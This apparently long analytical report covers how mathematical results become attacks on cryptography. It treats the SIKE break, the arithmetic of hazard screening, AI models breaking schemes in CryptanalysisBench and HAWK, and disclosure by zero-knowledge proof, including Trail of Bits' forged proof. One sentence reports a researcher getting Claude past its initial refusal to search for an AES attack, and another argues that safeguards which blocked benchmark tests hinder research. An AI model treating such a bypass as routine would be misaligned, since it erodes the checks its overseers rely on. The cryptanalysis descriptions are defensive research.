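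Researchers already had reasons to distrust the extra points. The slides for a talk by Castryck and Decru (2023), also called *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, list two earlier ways of exploiting them. In 2016 four cryptographers showed that an attacker who sends Alice doctored points and watches whether the exchange succeeds can work out a key that she reuses. SIKE has a check that stops this. In 2017 one of the four, Christophe Petit, used genuine points to break variants in which one walk is much longer than the other, and he later improved the attack with six colleagues. It didn't work on SIKE because SIKE's walks are nearly balanced (3¹³⁷ is only about 2.2 times 2²¹⁶). So for five years specialists knew which part of the system to worry about, but none of them published an attack that worked on SIKE.

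### How the attack works

Thomas Decru was originally trying to extend SIDH to another type of cryptography. When that failed, he thought his approach might work as an attack on SIDH instead. He and Wouter Castryck, a colleague at KU Leuven, went through the literature and came across Kani's paper. Castryck told Quanta Magazine that the theorem was "almost immediately applicable to SIDH" and that the attack followed in one or two days. They posted the attack on 30 July 2022, 25 days after NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition.

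The attacker guesses Bob's walk a few steps at a time and, as *POKEx* (2026) explains, uses Kani's theorem to check each guess. The attacker builds a curve from the guess, glues it to Bob's published curve, and then applies a series of maps that Bob's extra points determine. If the guess is right, the theorem guarantees that the last map splits the result into two separate elliptic curves. A wrong guess should almost never produce a split; the chance is about 1 in 10¹²⁹, based on a rough estimate by Castryck and Decru.

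The theorem applies only if two degrees add up to the right total. Suppose Bob takes three steps, with a combined degree of 3³ = 27, and Alice takes five, with a combined degree of 2⁵ = 32. The attacker then needs a map of degree 5 to make up the difference. SIKE's starting curve has a symmetry that lets anyone build a map of degree *u*² + 4*v*² for whole numbers *u* and *v*, which includes degree 5 because 5 = 1² + 4 × 1².

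If the attacker guesses only Bob's first step, the two remaining steps have combined degree 9. Subtracting 9 from a larger power of two always gives a number that leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, such as 16 − 9 = 7. No number of the form *u*² + 4*v*² has that remainder, so the attacker can't test this guess. If the attacker guesses the first two steps, the last one has degree 3, and 8 − 3 = 5 does have the required form, so the guess can be tested. The basic attack therefore guesses two steps at once, choosing among nine possibilities.

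Finding all 137 steps takes about 300 tests on average, because Bob's extra points in SIKE let an attacker check each step separately. Similarly, a thief who can only test whole combinations on a four-digit padlock may need 10,000 tries, but 40 are enough if the lock clicks at each correct digit.

On one processor core, the program took 62 minutes to break the smallest version of SIKE and 20 hours and 37 minutes to break the largest. A scaled-down challenge, for which Microsoft had offered $50,000, took about six minutes. Two days after the paper appeared, Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, promised a live demonstration in under five minutes. Another expert soon cut the time for the smallest full version to ten minutes. According to *MCSI* (2026), a later attack removed the remaining restrictions and SIKE left the competition, while CSIDH, a related system that publishes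 no extra points, was unaffected.

### Eleven years with everything in print

Kani's theorem was harmless for fourteen years because there was nothing for it to break. It was then dangerous for eleven years, and apparently nobody knew. Jao said afterwards that the attack needed no new mathematics and that someone could have noticed it at any time.

Some researchers already had the relevant background. Kristin Lauter, who helped develop cryptography based on isogenies, had also worked on abelian surfaces, the objects that gluing produces. "So shame on me for not thinking about it," Lauter told Quanta Magazine. One of SIKE's designers was surprised that curves of genus two could reveal anything about elliptic curves, and Kani replied that using them this way had been the whole strategy since the 1980s.

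The experts who studied SIDH without finding the attack are much more likely to have shared a blind spot than to have each missed it independently. If 30 teams had each had an independent 20% chance of finding the attack, the chance that all 30 would miss it would have been 0.8³⁰, or about 1 in 800. If they shared a blind spot, the thirtieth review added very little to the first. Progress toward the attack also clustered in time. Just before posting their paper, Castryck and Decru learned that Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale were working on related ideas.

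### Eighty hazards in a million results

SIDH is a single miss, which isn't enough to estimate how often reviews miss hazards. To illustrate what a finding of no hazard is worth, suppose that 1 result in 10,000 is hazardous and that a review detects 20% of hazards. Both numbers are made up, since nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 results is hazardous, and a review detects 20% of the hazardous results and clears all the harmless ones. Among a million results, 100 are hazardous, and the review clears 80 of them along with the 999,900 harmless results. The chance that a cleared result is hazardous is therefore 80 in 999,980, or about 1 in 12,500, which is only slightly lower than the 1 in 10,000 chance before the review. If the review detects 90% of hazardous results, it clears only 10 of them, and the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000.

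In general, if a fraction *h* of results are hazardous and the review detects a fraction *d* of those, the chance of a hazard after a clean verdict is

*h*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *hd*).

When hazards are rare, the denominator is almost 1, so the verdict multiplies the risk by about 1 − *d*. False alarms make little difference to this result, although they matter much more to the people who read the flagged papers. If the review flagged 1% of the harmless results, the 1 in 12,500 would become about 1 in 12,400.

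These risks are small for one theorem, but provers produce many. If each of OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hazardous, the chance that at least one was hazardous would be 7.0% without a review. A review that catches 20% of hazardous results would lower it to 5.6%, and one that catches 90% would lower it to 0.7%.

A weak review may still be worth doing. If a broken cipher costs $10 billion, a hazard of 1 in 10,000 represents an expected loss of $1 million per result. Even a review that catches only 20% of hazards saves $200,000 of that, twice what the AES search cost, provided that whoever gets the warning can prevent the harm. But the benefit comes from the hazards the review catches, and an author whose result passes learns very little about whether it is hazardous.

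### Where the detection rate comes from

A review can look only for dangers to systems that exist or that somebody has thought of. Suppose that 40% of hazardous results threaten such systems, and the rest threaten systems that people will design later. A review that catches half of the first group and none of the second catches 20% of all hazardous results. Even a review that caught everything in the first group would catch only 40%, and a clean verdict from it would lower a risk of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 16,700.

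Testing a review on known hazards measures only how well it does on the first group, and it takes many tests. If reviewers find ten out of ten planted hazards, their true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, since reviewers with that rate would find all ten about one time in twenty. To show a rate of at least 90% by the same standard, they would need to find 29 out of 29.

Few real cases are available to plant among the results under review, and reviewers may recognise the famous ones. If a current AI model were asked whether Kani's theorem could harm anyone, its answer would show only that its training data covered the attack on SIKE. A fair test would need a model trained on nothing later than July 2022. To test what a reviewer could have concluded in 1997, the training data would also have to exclude SIDH, which did not yet exist.

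### Measuring the distance to use

How many hazards emerge only later depends partly on how long people take to find a use for mathematics. No study seems to have measured this delay for harmful uses, but several have measured something related.

*The dual frontier* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2017) linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research articles through their citations. A paper that a patent cites directly is at distance 1, a paper cited by that paper is at distance 2, and so on. Of the papers cited at least once, 80% connected to a later patent, typically at a distance of 2 to 4. Mathematics was among the fields furthest from patents. A reviewer who considers only a theorem's immediate consequences would therefore miss most of its uses.

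A paper can be counted in the 80% without having been useful. If ten later papers cite each paper, then after four links a paper can connect to 10,000 others, and a patent will probably cite at least one of them. The inventor may never have needed the original result. Patents also miss some of the uses that matter most here, because thieves and intelligence agencies usually don't patent their methods.

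Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for papers that drew little attention for years and then suddenly became popular. They examined 22 million papers from every field, published between 1900 and 2011 and cited at least once. Their score uses a straight line drawn from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year. For each year, they take how far the paper fell below the line, divide it by that year's citations if there was more than one, and add up the results. A paper with yearly citations of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 scores 2.5 + 5 + 7.5 = 15, while a paper whose citations grew steadily scores 0. The year of awakening is the year in which the paper's citations are furthest from the line.

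The ten highest-scoring papers in mathematics are:

| Author | Published | Awakened | Years asleep |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wiener | 1938 | 2001 | 63 |
| Leray | 1934 | 1995 | 61 |
| Pringsheim | 1900 | 2005 | 105 |
| Jensen | 1906 | 2006 | 100 |
| Mann | 1953 | 2004 | 51 |
| Halpern | 1967 | 2004 | 37 |
| Haar | 1910 | 1988 | 78 |
| Weyl | 1912 | 2002 | 90 |
| Painlevé | 1902 | 1990 | 88 |
| Schmidt | 1907 | 1992 | 85 |

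Half of the ten papers went more than 80 years with few citations. A reviewer who monitored Jensen's paper for a whole career would have seen no surge in interest. But these papers were chosen as the most extreme cases, and citations are evidence of attention, weaker evidence of use, and weaker still of harm. Seven of the ten began to attract many citations between 1995 and 2006. This seems to reflect a change in how much people published, or in what computers let them do with old mathematics, more than separate discoveries.

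The study's most useful finding for a screener is that long-overlooked papers tend to be taken up by other disciplines. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring papers in all fields, about 80% received at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. The LLL and SIDH cases loosely fit this pattern, since the people who found the harmful use came from a different specialty from the people who proved the theorem. That is another reason to ask reviewers from outside the theorem's field.

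These delays are all measured up to the publication of a harmful use, so the true delay may be shorter than the public record suggests. IBM and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis some sixteen years before outsiders described it, and nobody can rule out that an agency had read Kani's paper with SIDH in mind before 2022.

### Theorems without a story

The best-known evidence for long delays is a set of stories, seven of which Rowlett collected in *The unplanned impact of mathematics* (2011). William Rowan Hamilton discovered quaternions, a four-dimensional number system, in 1843, and programmers now use them to rotate objects in computer games. Bernhard Riemann described curved spaces in 1854, and Einstein used them in his 1915 theory of gravity. Leonhard Euler's 1735 solution to a puzzle about the bridges of Königsberg led to topology, which found few practical uses until the 1990s.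 In the 1970s the engineer Gordon Lang built a modem around the best way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. Donald Coxeter, who had explained the geometry to Lang, was "appalled that his beautiful theories had been sullied in this way".

Rowlett collected these stories by asking members of the British Society for the History of Mathematics for little-known examples of unplanned impact. That was a sensible way to argue against funding bodies that wanted researchers to predict the impact of their work. The stories can show how long some theorems took to become useful, but not how often theorems become useful, because a theorem that was never used would not have been included.

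The same problem affects the cases of harm. People know about Kani's theorem because it was used to break SIKE, but nobody has written the history of the thousands of other theorems about curves from the 1990s that have led to no attack. Similarly, people remember Hardy's claim that number theory would have no warlike use but have forgotten many equally confident claims that turned out to be true.

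Selection can also make delays look shorter than they are. Nobody can yet report a 50-year delay for a theorem from 1990. Ke and colleagues' data end in 2011, so a paper from 1997 that became important in 2022 would count as an ordinary neglected paper.

To correct for all this, one would have to pick theorems at random and follow them all. The large citation studies come closer to this than the stories do, and they are fairly reassuring. Ke and colleagues stress that sleeping papers are not anomalies, because scores run continuously with no natural dividing line. But the vast majority of papers score low, and nearly 90% have already fallen well below their peak. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) adds, from earlier work by van Raan, that the longer a paper has been deeply asleep, the less likely it is to wake, with the chance falling as a power law. Each doubling of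 the time asleep therefore divides the chance by the same factor, so it gets small without reaching zero.

The low base rate is therefore a good reason to be calm about an ordinary theorem. In the calculation above, 9,999 results in 10,000 were harmless before anyone reviewed them, and the 20% review added almost nothing to that reassurance. It is easy to credit the review by mistake, because a screening office that clears everything it sees will be right nearly every time.

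The base rate also depends on the kind of result. If 1 in 100 new algorithms for lattice problems were hazardous, a review that catches 20% of hazards would lower the risk for a cleared paper only to about 1 in 125, which would reassure few people. Even if very few theorems break a cipher, the share of ciphers that are broken may not be small. Ward Beullens of IBM broke Rainbow, another candidate in NIST's competition, in a weekend, one round before SIKE was broken.

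### Time to adapt

A long delay gives people time to prepare, and the system at risk may no longer be in use when it ends. SIKE was still a candidate for standardisation when researchers broke it, and NIST had already chosen other systems. Jao was disappointed, but told Quanta Magazine that "at least it got broken now". Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on real internet connections in 2019, but they had combined it with an older elliptic-curve method, so breaking SIKE alone would not have exposed the traffic.

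This worked because academics found the attack and published it. If a thief had found it, the defenders would have had no warning and would have spent the delay installing SIKE. Systems can also stay in use for as long as the delays last. RSA is 49 years old and still in use. Replacing a cipher doesn't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded, so a theorem that becomes dangerous in 2050 could expose what people sent in 2026.

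### Whether AI shortens the wait

The 25 years between Kani's theorem and the attack had two parts, and AI should affect them differently. During the last eleven years, the theorem and SIDH were both in print, but nobody connected them. Once Castryck and Decru had found Kani's paper, they needed only a day or two. Current models are good at searching a large literature for a theorem that fits, and for a system as prominent as SIDH they might reduce those eleven years to weeks.

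Some evidence from 2026 suggests that capable AI models shorten the delay between a mathematical result and an attack that uses it. Claude improved a 2013 attack on weakened AES in about a week, once a researcher had got it past its early refusal to search. It also completed the attack on HAWK about a year after van Gent and Pulles published the theorem the attack needed. Both cases come from a company describing its own successes, and it hasn't said how many similar searches failed. People also sometimes found attacks quickly without AI, as when Shamir broke the knapsack cipher before the LLL paper had reached a journal. Two quick discoveries don't establish that the typical delay has fallen, and nobody seems to have compared delays before and after capable models became available.

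The first fourteen years are harder to shorten, because no search in 1997 could have connected Kani's theorem to a system that nobody had proposed. AI may speed up the design of new systems, in which case old theorems will become dangerous sooner, but reviewers still won't be able to test a theorem against systems that haven't been designed yet.

Better search would therefore make a finding of no hazard more informative about present systems, but the finding would still be almost uninformative about future ones. It would also go out of date faster. If today's models had existed when SIDH appeared, a finding of no hazard for Kani's theorem might have been sound for fourteen years and then worthless within a few weeks of Jao and De Feo's paper.

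## Starting from the systems at risk

A review of Kani's theorem in 1997 could not have found the danger to SIDH, which was not proposed until 2011. From then on, anyone could have found it by testing SIDH against published theorems. Screeners can therefore list the assumptions that systems in use depend on and keep trying to break them with any available mathematics, old or new, instead of asking what each theorem could harm.

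Starting from the systems takes less work than starting from the theorems because there are far fewer systems. If a country depends on 20 hardness assumptions and each attack costs $100,000, as the AES search did, attacking each assumption four times a year would cost $8 million. That is about a ninth of the cost of checking OpenAI's October manuscripts against a single target.

### Listing the assumptions

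An organisation first has to find out which algorithms it uses. On 2 December 2026 the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive US systems to do this, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* cites an official October audit that found federal agencies had not fully identified their vulnerable systems.

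Somebody also has to write down what each algorithm assumes and keep the entry current. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes how HAWK's assumptions changed. HAWK's designers began with the problem of finding a hidden transformation between two lattices, then narrowed this to a more special kind of lattice, and later declared some extra symmetries harmless by definition. The security proofs became more rigorous over the years, but they rested on less clean assumptions. An entry that read "lattice problems are hard" would have hidden these changes, each of which was a good place to look for an attack.

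### NIST's competitions

NIST has organised this kind of testing since the 1990s. Teams submit designs with working code, anyone may attack them, and the agency drops the weak ones over several rounds. In September 2022 it began an extra competition for signature schemes, partly because its earlier choices relied heavily on structured lattices, according to Quantum Computing Report.

Researchers quickly found attacks on the submitted schemes. Smith-Tone (2023), in *OFFICIAL COMMENT*, pointed out that brute force would break 3WISE in about 2¹³¹ basic operations, fewer than the 2¹⁴³ the rules required. The submitter agreed that 3WISE was insecure but left it in the competition so that others could learn from it. Twelve days later Suhl (2023), in *Round 1 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, announced a program that could forge signatures in another scheme, EHTv3, after analyzing 500,000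 genuine ones for about 122 core-hours.

An attack doesn't always end a scheme's candidacy. In February 2026, *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT* (Le, 2026) reported an attack that weakened 8 of the 11 proposed versions of a scheme called SNOVA, but NIST still advanced SNOVA in May. Teams may adjust their designs between rounds. Liu (2025) wrote on NIST's behalf, in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, that earlier attacks had also led to corrections in schemes that the agency later standardised.

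HAWK was among the nine candidates in NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), having survived two rounds of expert review over two years. But in its report on the second round, NIST warned that a primary challenge for HAWK would be gaining a fuller understanding of its "relatively novel security assumptions", and encouraged more work on the lattice problem that Claude would soon weaken.

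Anthropic gave the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July. The designers had already had weeks to check the attack when they withdrew HAWK the next day.

HAWK's designers could have kept a version of it. The attack lowered the estimated work for the largest size, HAWK-1024, from 2²⁸⁸ operations to 2¹⁸², which is still infeasible. But restoring the intended security margin meant doubling the parameters or changing the construction, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that the team thought either would make HAWK uncompetitive. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. The team had deliberately pushed for efficiency and, in his words, "went one step too far".

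HAWK is good evidence for starting from the target, because NIST named the doubtful assumption and a determined search then broke it before anyone relied on it. It is weaker evidence for expert review, since two rounds of review had missed a step that Daniël van Gent called modest in hindsight. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), argues that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at cryptanalysis, because the world is just now choosing its next set of hard problems. I think that's right for candidates like HAWK, but it's less comforting for RSA and elliptic curves, which people already use.

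### Testing the attacks

Inviting everyone to attack a system also brings in attacks that don't work. On 25 June 2026, four researchers published a method that would recover HAWK keys in polynomial time if four plausible guesses about number theory held. That would have been a far worse break than Anthropic's.

The method repeats a step until it succeeds, so its speed depends on how rare success is. Saarinen built it with two AI models in 48 hours, using perhaps a few hundred prompts. In dimension 8, the step succeeded 17 times in 2,467 tries. In dimension 16, it failed all 51 times. The paper predicted that the number of repetitions would grow roughly as the cube of the dimension, so doubling the dimension should have multiplied it by about 8. A closely related quantity instead rose from 242 to 87,330, a factor of about 360. Saarinen traced the problem to the fourth guess. Tests in two small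 dimensions can't establish how a method behaves in dimension 512, but one of the paper's authors later acknowledged that the guess was invalid.

### CryptanalysisBench

Models can attack many systems in parallel, so it helps to measure how well they do this. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) contains 191 cryptographic schemes, mostly from NIST's competitions. For 49 of them, people have published attacks that a computer can carry out. The other 142 had no known attack fast enough to use in the test, so the benchmark includes both the originals and weakened versions at three levels of difficulty.

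A model receives a scheme's source code and normally has two hours to attack it. A separate program holds the secret key and answers only the questions the rules allow. In one common game, the attacker submits two messages, the program encrypts one of them, and the attacker must say which one. Guessing works half the time, so an attack must win at least 17 games out of 20, which a guesser would manage about once in 800 attempts. The model's final answer is a script that has to work unaided against new keys, so no expert needs to judge it.

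These are the percentages of schemes that each model broke:

| Schemes | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos 5, 16 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Known attack | 65.3 | 73.5 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 85.7 | 95.9 |
| Weakened, easy | 14.3 | 22.1 | 17.1 | 19.3 | 35.7 | 48.6 |
| Weakened, medium | 9.3 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 23.6 | 30.7 |
| Weakened, hard | 8.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 16.9 | 22.5 |
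| Full strength | 4.4 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 8.9 | 15.6 |

Mythos 5 succeeded on 57 of the 142 schemes only when given 16 hours. In about 49 of those cases, it had already found the weakness within two hours, so the extra time mostly went into programming. No model broke SIKE within two hours, but Mythos 5 broke it in 8.9 hours using Castryck and Decru's published attack.

The last row is less alarming than it looks because only two of the 14 schemes broken at full strength had flawed designs. The five models together broke all 14 in two hours. Of the other 12, ten had bugs in their code and two had vague specifications.

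One was SpoC, a cipher that also detects tampering. A version of it skips an initial scrambling step when the message is empty. An attacker can use two well-chosen queries to learn the cipher's entire internal state after a single scrambling. Anyone can run the scrambling backwards, so that state reveals the key. Two models found this attack independently, and Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of it.

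The other was KINDI, whose designers had left out a standard safeguard because they had a proof that it was unnecessary. The proof relied on a lemma that only one encrypted message could decrypt to any given key. Mythos 5 found that slightly altered messages can decrypt to the same key, and used this to recover the secret. The false lemma had been public since the scheme entered NIST's competition.

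The benchmark can count only attacks that run to completion, so it couldn't have scored the improved attack on seven-round AES. Models may also have read about most of the known attacks and could be recalling them. As a control, Fluri and colleagues used AIMer, a signature scheme whose best attack appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. Some models broke easier versions with simpler methods, but none rediscovered the main idea of that attack.

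The scores date from July and omit GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, two of the strongest models at the time, because their safeguards blocked the tests. Fluri and colleagues could use Mythos 5 only because some of them worked at Anthropic. Saarinen argues that researchers need powerful open models because safeguards meant to stop attackers also prevent researchers from measuring what attackers might do.

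### When to test again

It makes sense to repeat the tests when people adopt a system, when computers get faster and, now just as much, when models improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 9 of the 49 schemes with known attacks, while Sonnet 5 broke 37.

Little-studied ciphers probably deserve priority. LEA, an international standard for small devices, scrambles data in 24 rounds. The best published attack on a 13-round version needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Anthropic says that Claude has found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher has not been broken, but anyone who had judged its safety margin by the published attacks would have badly overestimated it.

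### Two padlocks on one door

Tests will miss some attacks, so it makes sense to build systems that can survive a failure. A hybrid scheme protects the same message with two different methods, which NIST compares to putting two padlocks on one door.

For example, suppose an elliptic-curve exchange gives Alice and Bob the digit 7, and ML-KEM gives them the digit 8. They add the two and use the last digit of the sum, 5, as their key. An eavesdropper who breaks the elliptic-curve exchange learns the 7, but the key could still be any digit. Real systems use a hash function to combine much longer secrets. With hybrid signatures, the receiver accepts a message only if both signatures are valid.

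Encrypting a message with two methods, so that an attacker must break both, can protect it without anyone foreseeing which method will fail or why. If each method had an independent 10% chance of failing while the message still mattered, the chance that both would fail would be 1%. That calculation requires the failures to be independent. A single theorem might break both parts of a hybrid of two lattice schemes, and once somebody builds a large quantum computer, the elliptic curve in the usual hybrid will add no protection. The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* reports that Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT recommends combining several systems. Doing so makes messages longer and requires more computing.

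### Changing the locks

Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace a cryptographic algorithm quickly. A programmer can write code that says "use the approved signature method" and name that method in one place, instead of writing RSA into a thousand files. The device running the software also needs spare memory and processing power, because the replacement may have larger keys.

Hardware is harder to repair. Many devices check a signature before they install an update, and the method they use is fixed in the chip. If that method fails, an attacker can sign false updates, and the owner can't safely send a repair as an update. The NSA therefore wants buyers to insist on quantum-resistant signatures before they acquire equipment.

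Agility can also create a weakness when people leave the old algorithm enabled. The 512-bit primes that researchers attacked in 2015 were mostly left over from American export rules of the 1990s. Modern browsers didn't request them, but an attacker who intercepted a connection could make both sides use them.

A replacement has to exist before anyone needs it. NIST has standardised SLH-DSA, a signature method based on hash functions, alongside the lattice-based ML-DSA. In 2025 it also chose HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. None of the eight candidates left in NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* relies on lattices.

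The move to post-quantum cryptography shows that replacing a system can help against a danger nobody planned for. NIST began the move because of quantum computers. The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 5 December are a separate problem, and they "have always existed", according to the joint statement in DT Next's *OpenAI, Anthropic to push forward post-quantum migration to first half of 2027*. They don't affect the new standards, so the same replacement deals with them. By the time of the announcement, 73% of human traffic through Cloudflare's network had post-quantum encryption, according to Fakti.bg's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption*.

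### Migration dates

The discoveries changed companies' timetables more than governments'. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) gives the earlier dates for US agencies, and ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* gives those for national security systems. The European and Cloudflare dates come from WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*, and the dates for the two AI companies come from The Straits Times.

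| Who | Before December 2026 | After the announcements |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies, most sensitive systems | Key exchange by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 | Same |
| US agencies, all systems | 2035 | Same |
| US national security systems | New commercial systems from 2027, outdated ones gone by 2030 | Same dates, but the NSA urged operators to speed up immediately |
| European Union, high-risk systems | End of 2030 | Same |
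| Cloudflare | 2029 | 2027, with most critical systems by the end of March |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Several years away | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |

NIST will discourage the vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Britain's cybersecurity agency aims for 2031 for organisations with high-value data, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives 2035 as the agency's target date for large organisations to finish the transition.

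OpenAI and Anthropic know what the weaknesses are, and Cloudflare's chief executive said that the company was acting on "new information", so their haste is some evidence that the danger is real, even without the details. It is doubtful that everyone else can follow. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, past changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years after standardisation. The first post-quantum standards came out in August 2024, so at that pace the change would finish between 2034 and 2044.

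### Recorded messages and unwritten assumptions

Even a quick replacement comes too late for messages that have already been recorded, and the NSA says adversaries are collecting them now. A hybrid of two encryption methods today therefore protects long-lived secrets better than a quick replacement later. Suppose a hospital sends a medical record in 2028 that should stay private for 50 years, and replaces its encryption in 2030. If somebody recorded the message and breaks the old method in 2045, the record is exposed 33 years too early. A hybrid in 2028 would have protected it as long as one of the two methods remained unbroken.

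Replacement also fails if there is nothing left to switch to. After the HAWK attack, the cryptographer Cong Ling and colleagues imagined a worst case in which AI breaks every cryptosystem humans have designed. A milder possibility is that all public-key methods fail while ciphers like AES survive. People would then have to share secret keys in advance again, as they did before the 1970s.

The method covers only the targets on the list, so it misses systems that nobody has reported and assumptions that designers didn't notice they were making. These gaps are fairly small in cryptography, because designers publish their assumptions and invite attacks on them.

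Most other fields have no such list. Banks document their risk models, but an assumption such as "not everyone will sell at once" may get little attention until a crash. People in a crowd rely on cameras being unable to follow them, and nobody has written down how good the cameras or algorithms would have to be to do so. Some privacy methods are an exception. For the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau used one that mathematically limits what the published figures can reveal about any person. In weapons physics, the main obstacles are scarce materials and secret engineering, and the people who know which calculations still hold others back can't publish the list. If one of those calculations became easy, there would be no alternative physics to switch to.

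## Deciding what to release, in what form and when

Suppose a screener has good reason to think that a new result would help someone break a cipher in use. The finder has at least three options between publishing everything and telling nobody: warn the people affected and publish later, publish the theorem without its proof, or publish a zero-knowledge proof that the finder has a method.

| Form of release | What defenders get | What attackers learn |
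|---|---|---|
| Full publication | The method, so they can check it and measure the danger | The method |
| Warning first, publication later | Time to replace the system | Nothing until publication, if nobody leaks |
| Theorem without proof | The size of the danger, on the finder's word | That a method probably exists, and how good it is |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The size of the danger, with evidence | That a method certainly exists, and how good it is |
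| Silence | Nothing | Nothing |

Knowing that a method exists can be valuable even to someone who learns no mathematics from the announcement. Suppose a thief could make $100 million by breaking a cipher, and searching for an attack costs $10 million. If she thinks the search has a 1% chance of success, her expected return is $1 million, so she doesn't try. Once a trustworthy company announces that it has an attack, she might raise her estimate to 50%, which makes her expected return $50 million, well above the cost of the search.

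It is standard practice to warn a software maker about a flaw before publishing the details. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the usual recommendation as publishing 30 days after a fix becomes available. This works when one company makes the software and can send everyone the fix. But RSA has no manufacturer, and replacing it takes years.

Some attacks allow a simpler demonstration than a zero-knowledge proof. If someone publishes the two prime factors of a well-known RSA challenge number, anyone can check them by multiplying, and the factors don't reveal the method used to find them. Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026) mentions that Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer, factored an 896-bit challenge number in September with help from Claude and up to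 2,048 graphics processors. But the finder has to be able to run the attack, so this doesn't work for attacks that need a quantum computer nobody has built.

### Google's withheld circuits

Google had to decide whether to publish its circuits for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography. Gidney had published similar improvements before, because defenders need to know what resources an attack would take. This time, some people objected to the plan to publish. Gidney thinks a quantum computer able to break ciphers probably won't exist within a few years, but puts the chance that one will above 10%. If one did exist by then, some companies, especially hardware makers, would not have replaced their systems in time, and details of a better attack might help attackers more than defenders.

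Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, give a further reason that applies to cryptocurrency. A coin keeps its value only while people trust the network behind it, so a false claim to have broken its cipher can do damage too. Google therefore wanted to show that its estimates were sound without handing over the circuits. After talking to the US government, it published the estimates on 31 March 2026 with a zero-knowledge proof. The complete attack would take a few minutes on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous requirement. (Each of the error-corrected qubits that the circuits use consists of hundreds of physical ones.)

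Google used software that runs a program on a secret input and proves what the output was. For example, someone could run an addition program on 2 and 3 and publish the output, 5, with the proof. Readers could be sure that the program had produced 5, but couldn't tell whether the input was 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Google's secret input was a circuit, and the program was a simulator that ran the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, stopped if any answer was wrong, and counted the qubits and gates.

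A circuit that gave wrong answers for 1% of inputs would pass this test with probability 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 2¹³¹. One that failed on 1 input in 10,000 would pass about 41% of the time, but Shor's method tolerates errors that rare. The proof covered a single point addition. Readers still had to judge how many additions a complete attack needs and whether Google's assumptions about future hardware were reasonable.

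Anyone trying to rebuild Google's circuits could also learn something about their design from the published numbers. The smaller circuit has 1,175 qubits, and storing one 256-bit number takes 256 of them, so the circuit has room for about 4.6 numbers. The point's two coordinates take up two of those, which leaves about 2.6 for division, the most demanding step. Trail of Bits pointed out that one well-known way of dividing needs 512 extra qubits to stay reversible, and these wouldn't fit, so Google must have found a way to avoid that overhead.

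### Forging the proof

About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published its own zero-knowledge proof, which exploited two flaws in the simulator to support a false claim. Google's software accepted it as proof that the company had a circuit with 1,164 qubits, fewer than either of Google's circuits, and no Toffoli gates. The circuit actually contained nearly six million Toffoli gates, and no quantum computer could have run it.

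Each operation in a circuit has a code from 0 to 17. The simulator used this code to look up first which counter to increase and then which operation to perform, but it never checked that the code was in range. With a suitable code above 17, the counter lookup read past the end of its list and into the list of operations, so the simulator carried out a Toffoli gate without counting it.

The simulator also failed to check that a gate acted on different bits. A Toffoli gate that uses the same bit for all three of its inputs turns a 1 into a 0 and leaves a 0 unchanged. This erases the bit's value, which a reversible circuit can't do. With erasure allowed, Trail of Bits could build an ordinary circuit and present it as a quantum one. Its first version was still 113 qubits too big to beat both of Google's circuits, so the company had to find a real improvement to Euclid's method to make it small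 enough.

Google fixed the flaws, which had not affected its own results. Until then, anyone who found them could have announced a fake breakthrough and caused the panic that Babbush and Neven wanted to prevent. An expert allowed to read the forged circuit would have noticed the strange codes, but a zero-knowledge proof hides the evidence of cheating along with the method. Readers had to trust a compiler and several pieces of software instead of experts on quantum circuits. Trail of Bits found the flaws only because Google had published the simulator and clear instructions for using it.

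### Gidney's case for open publication

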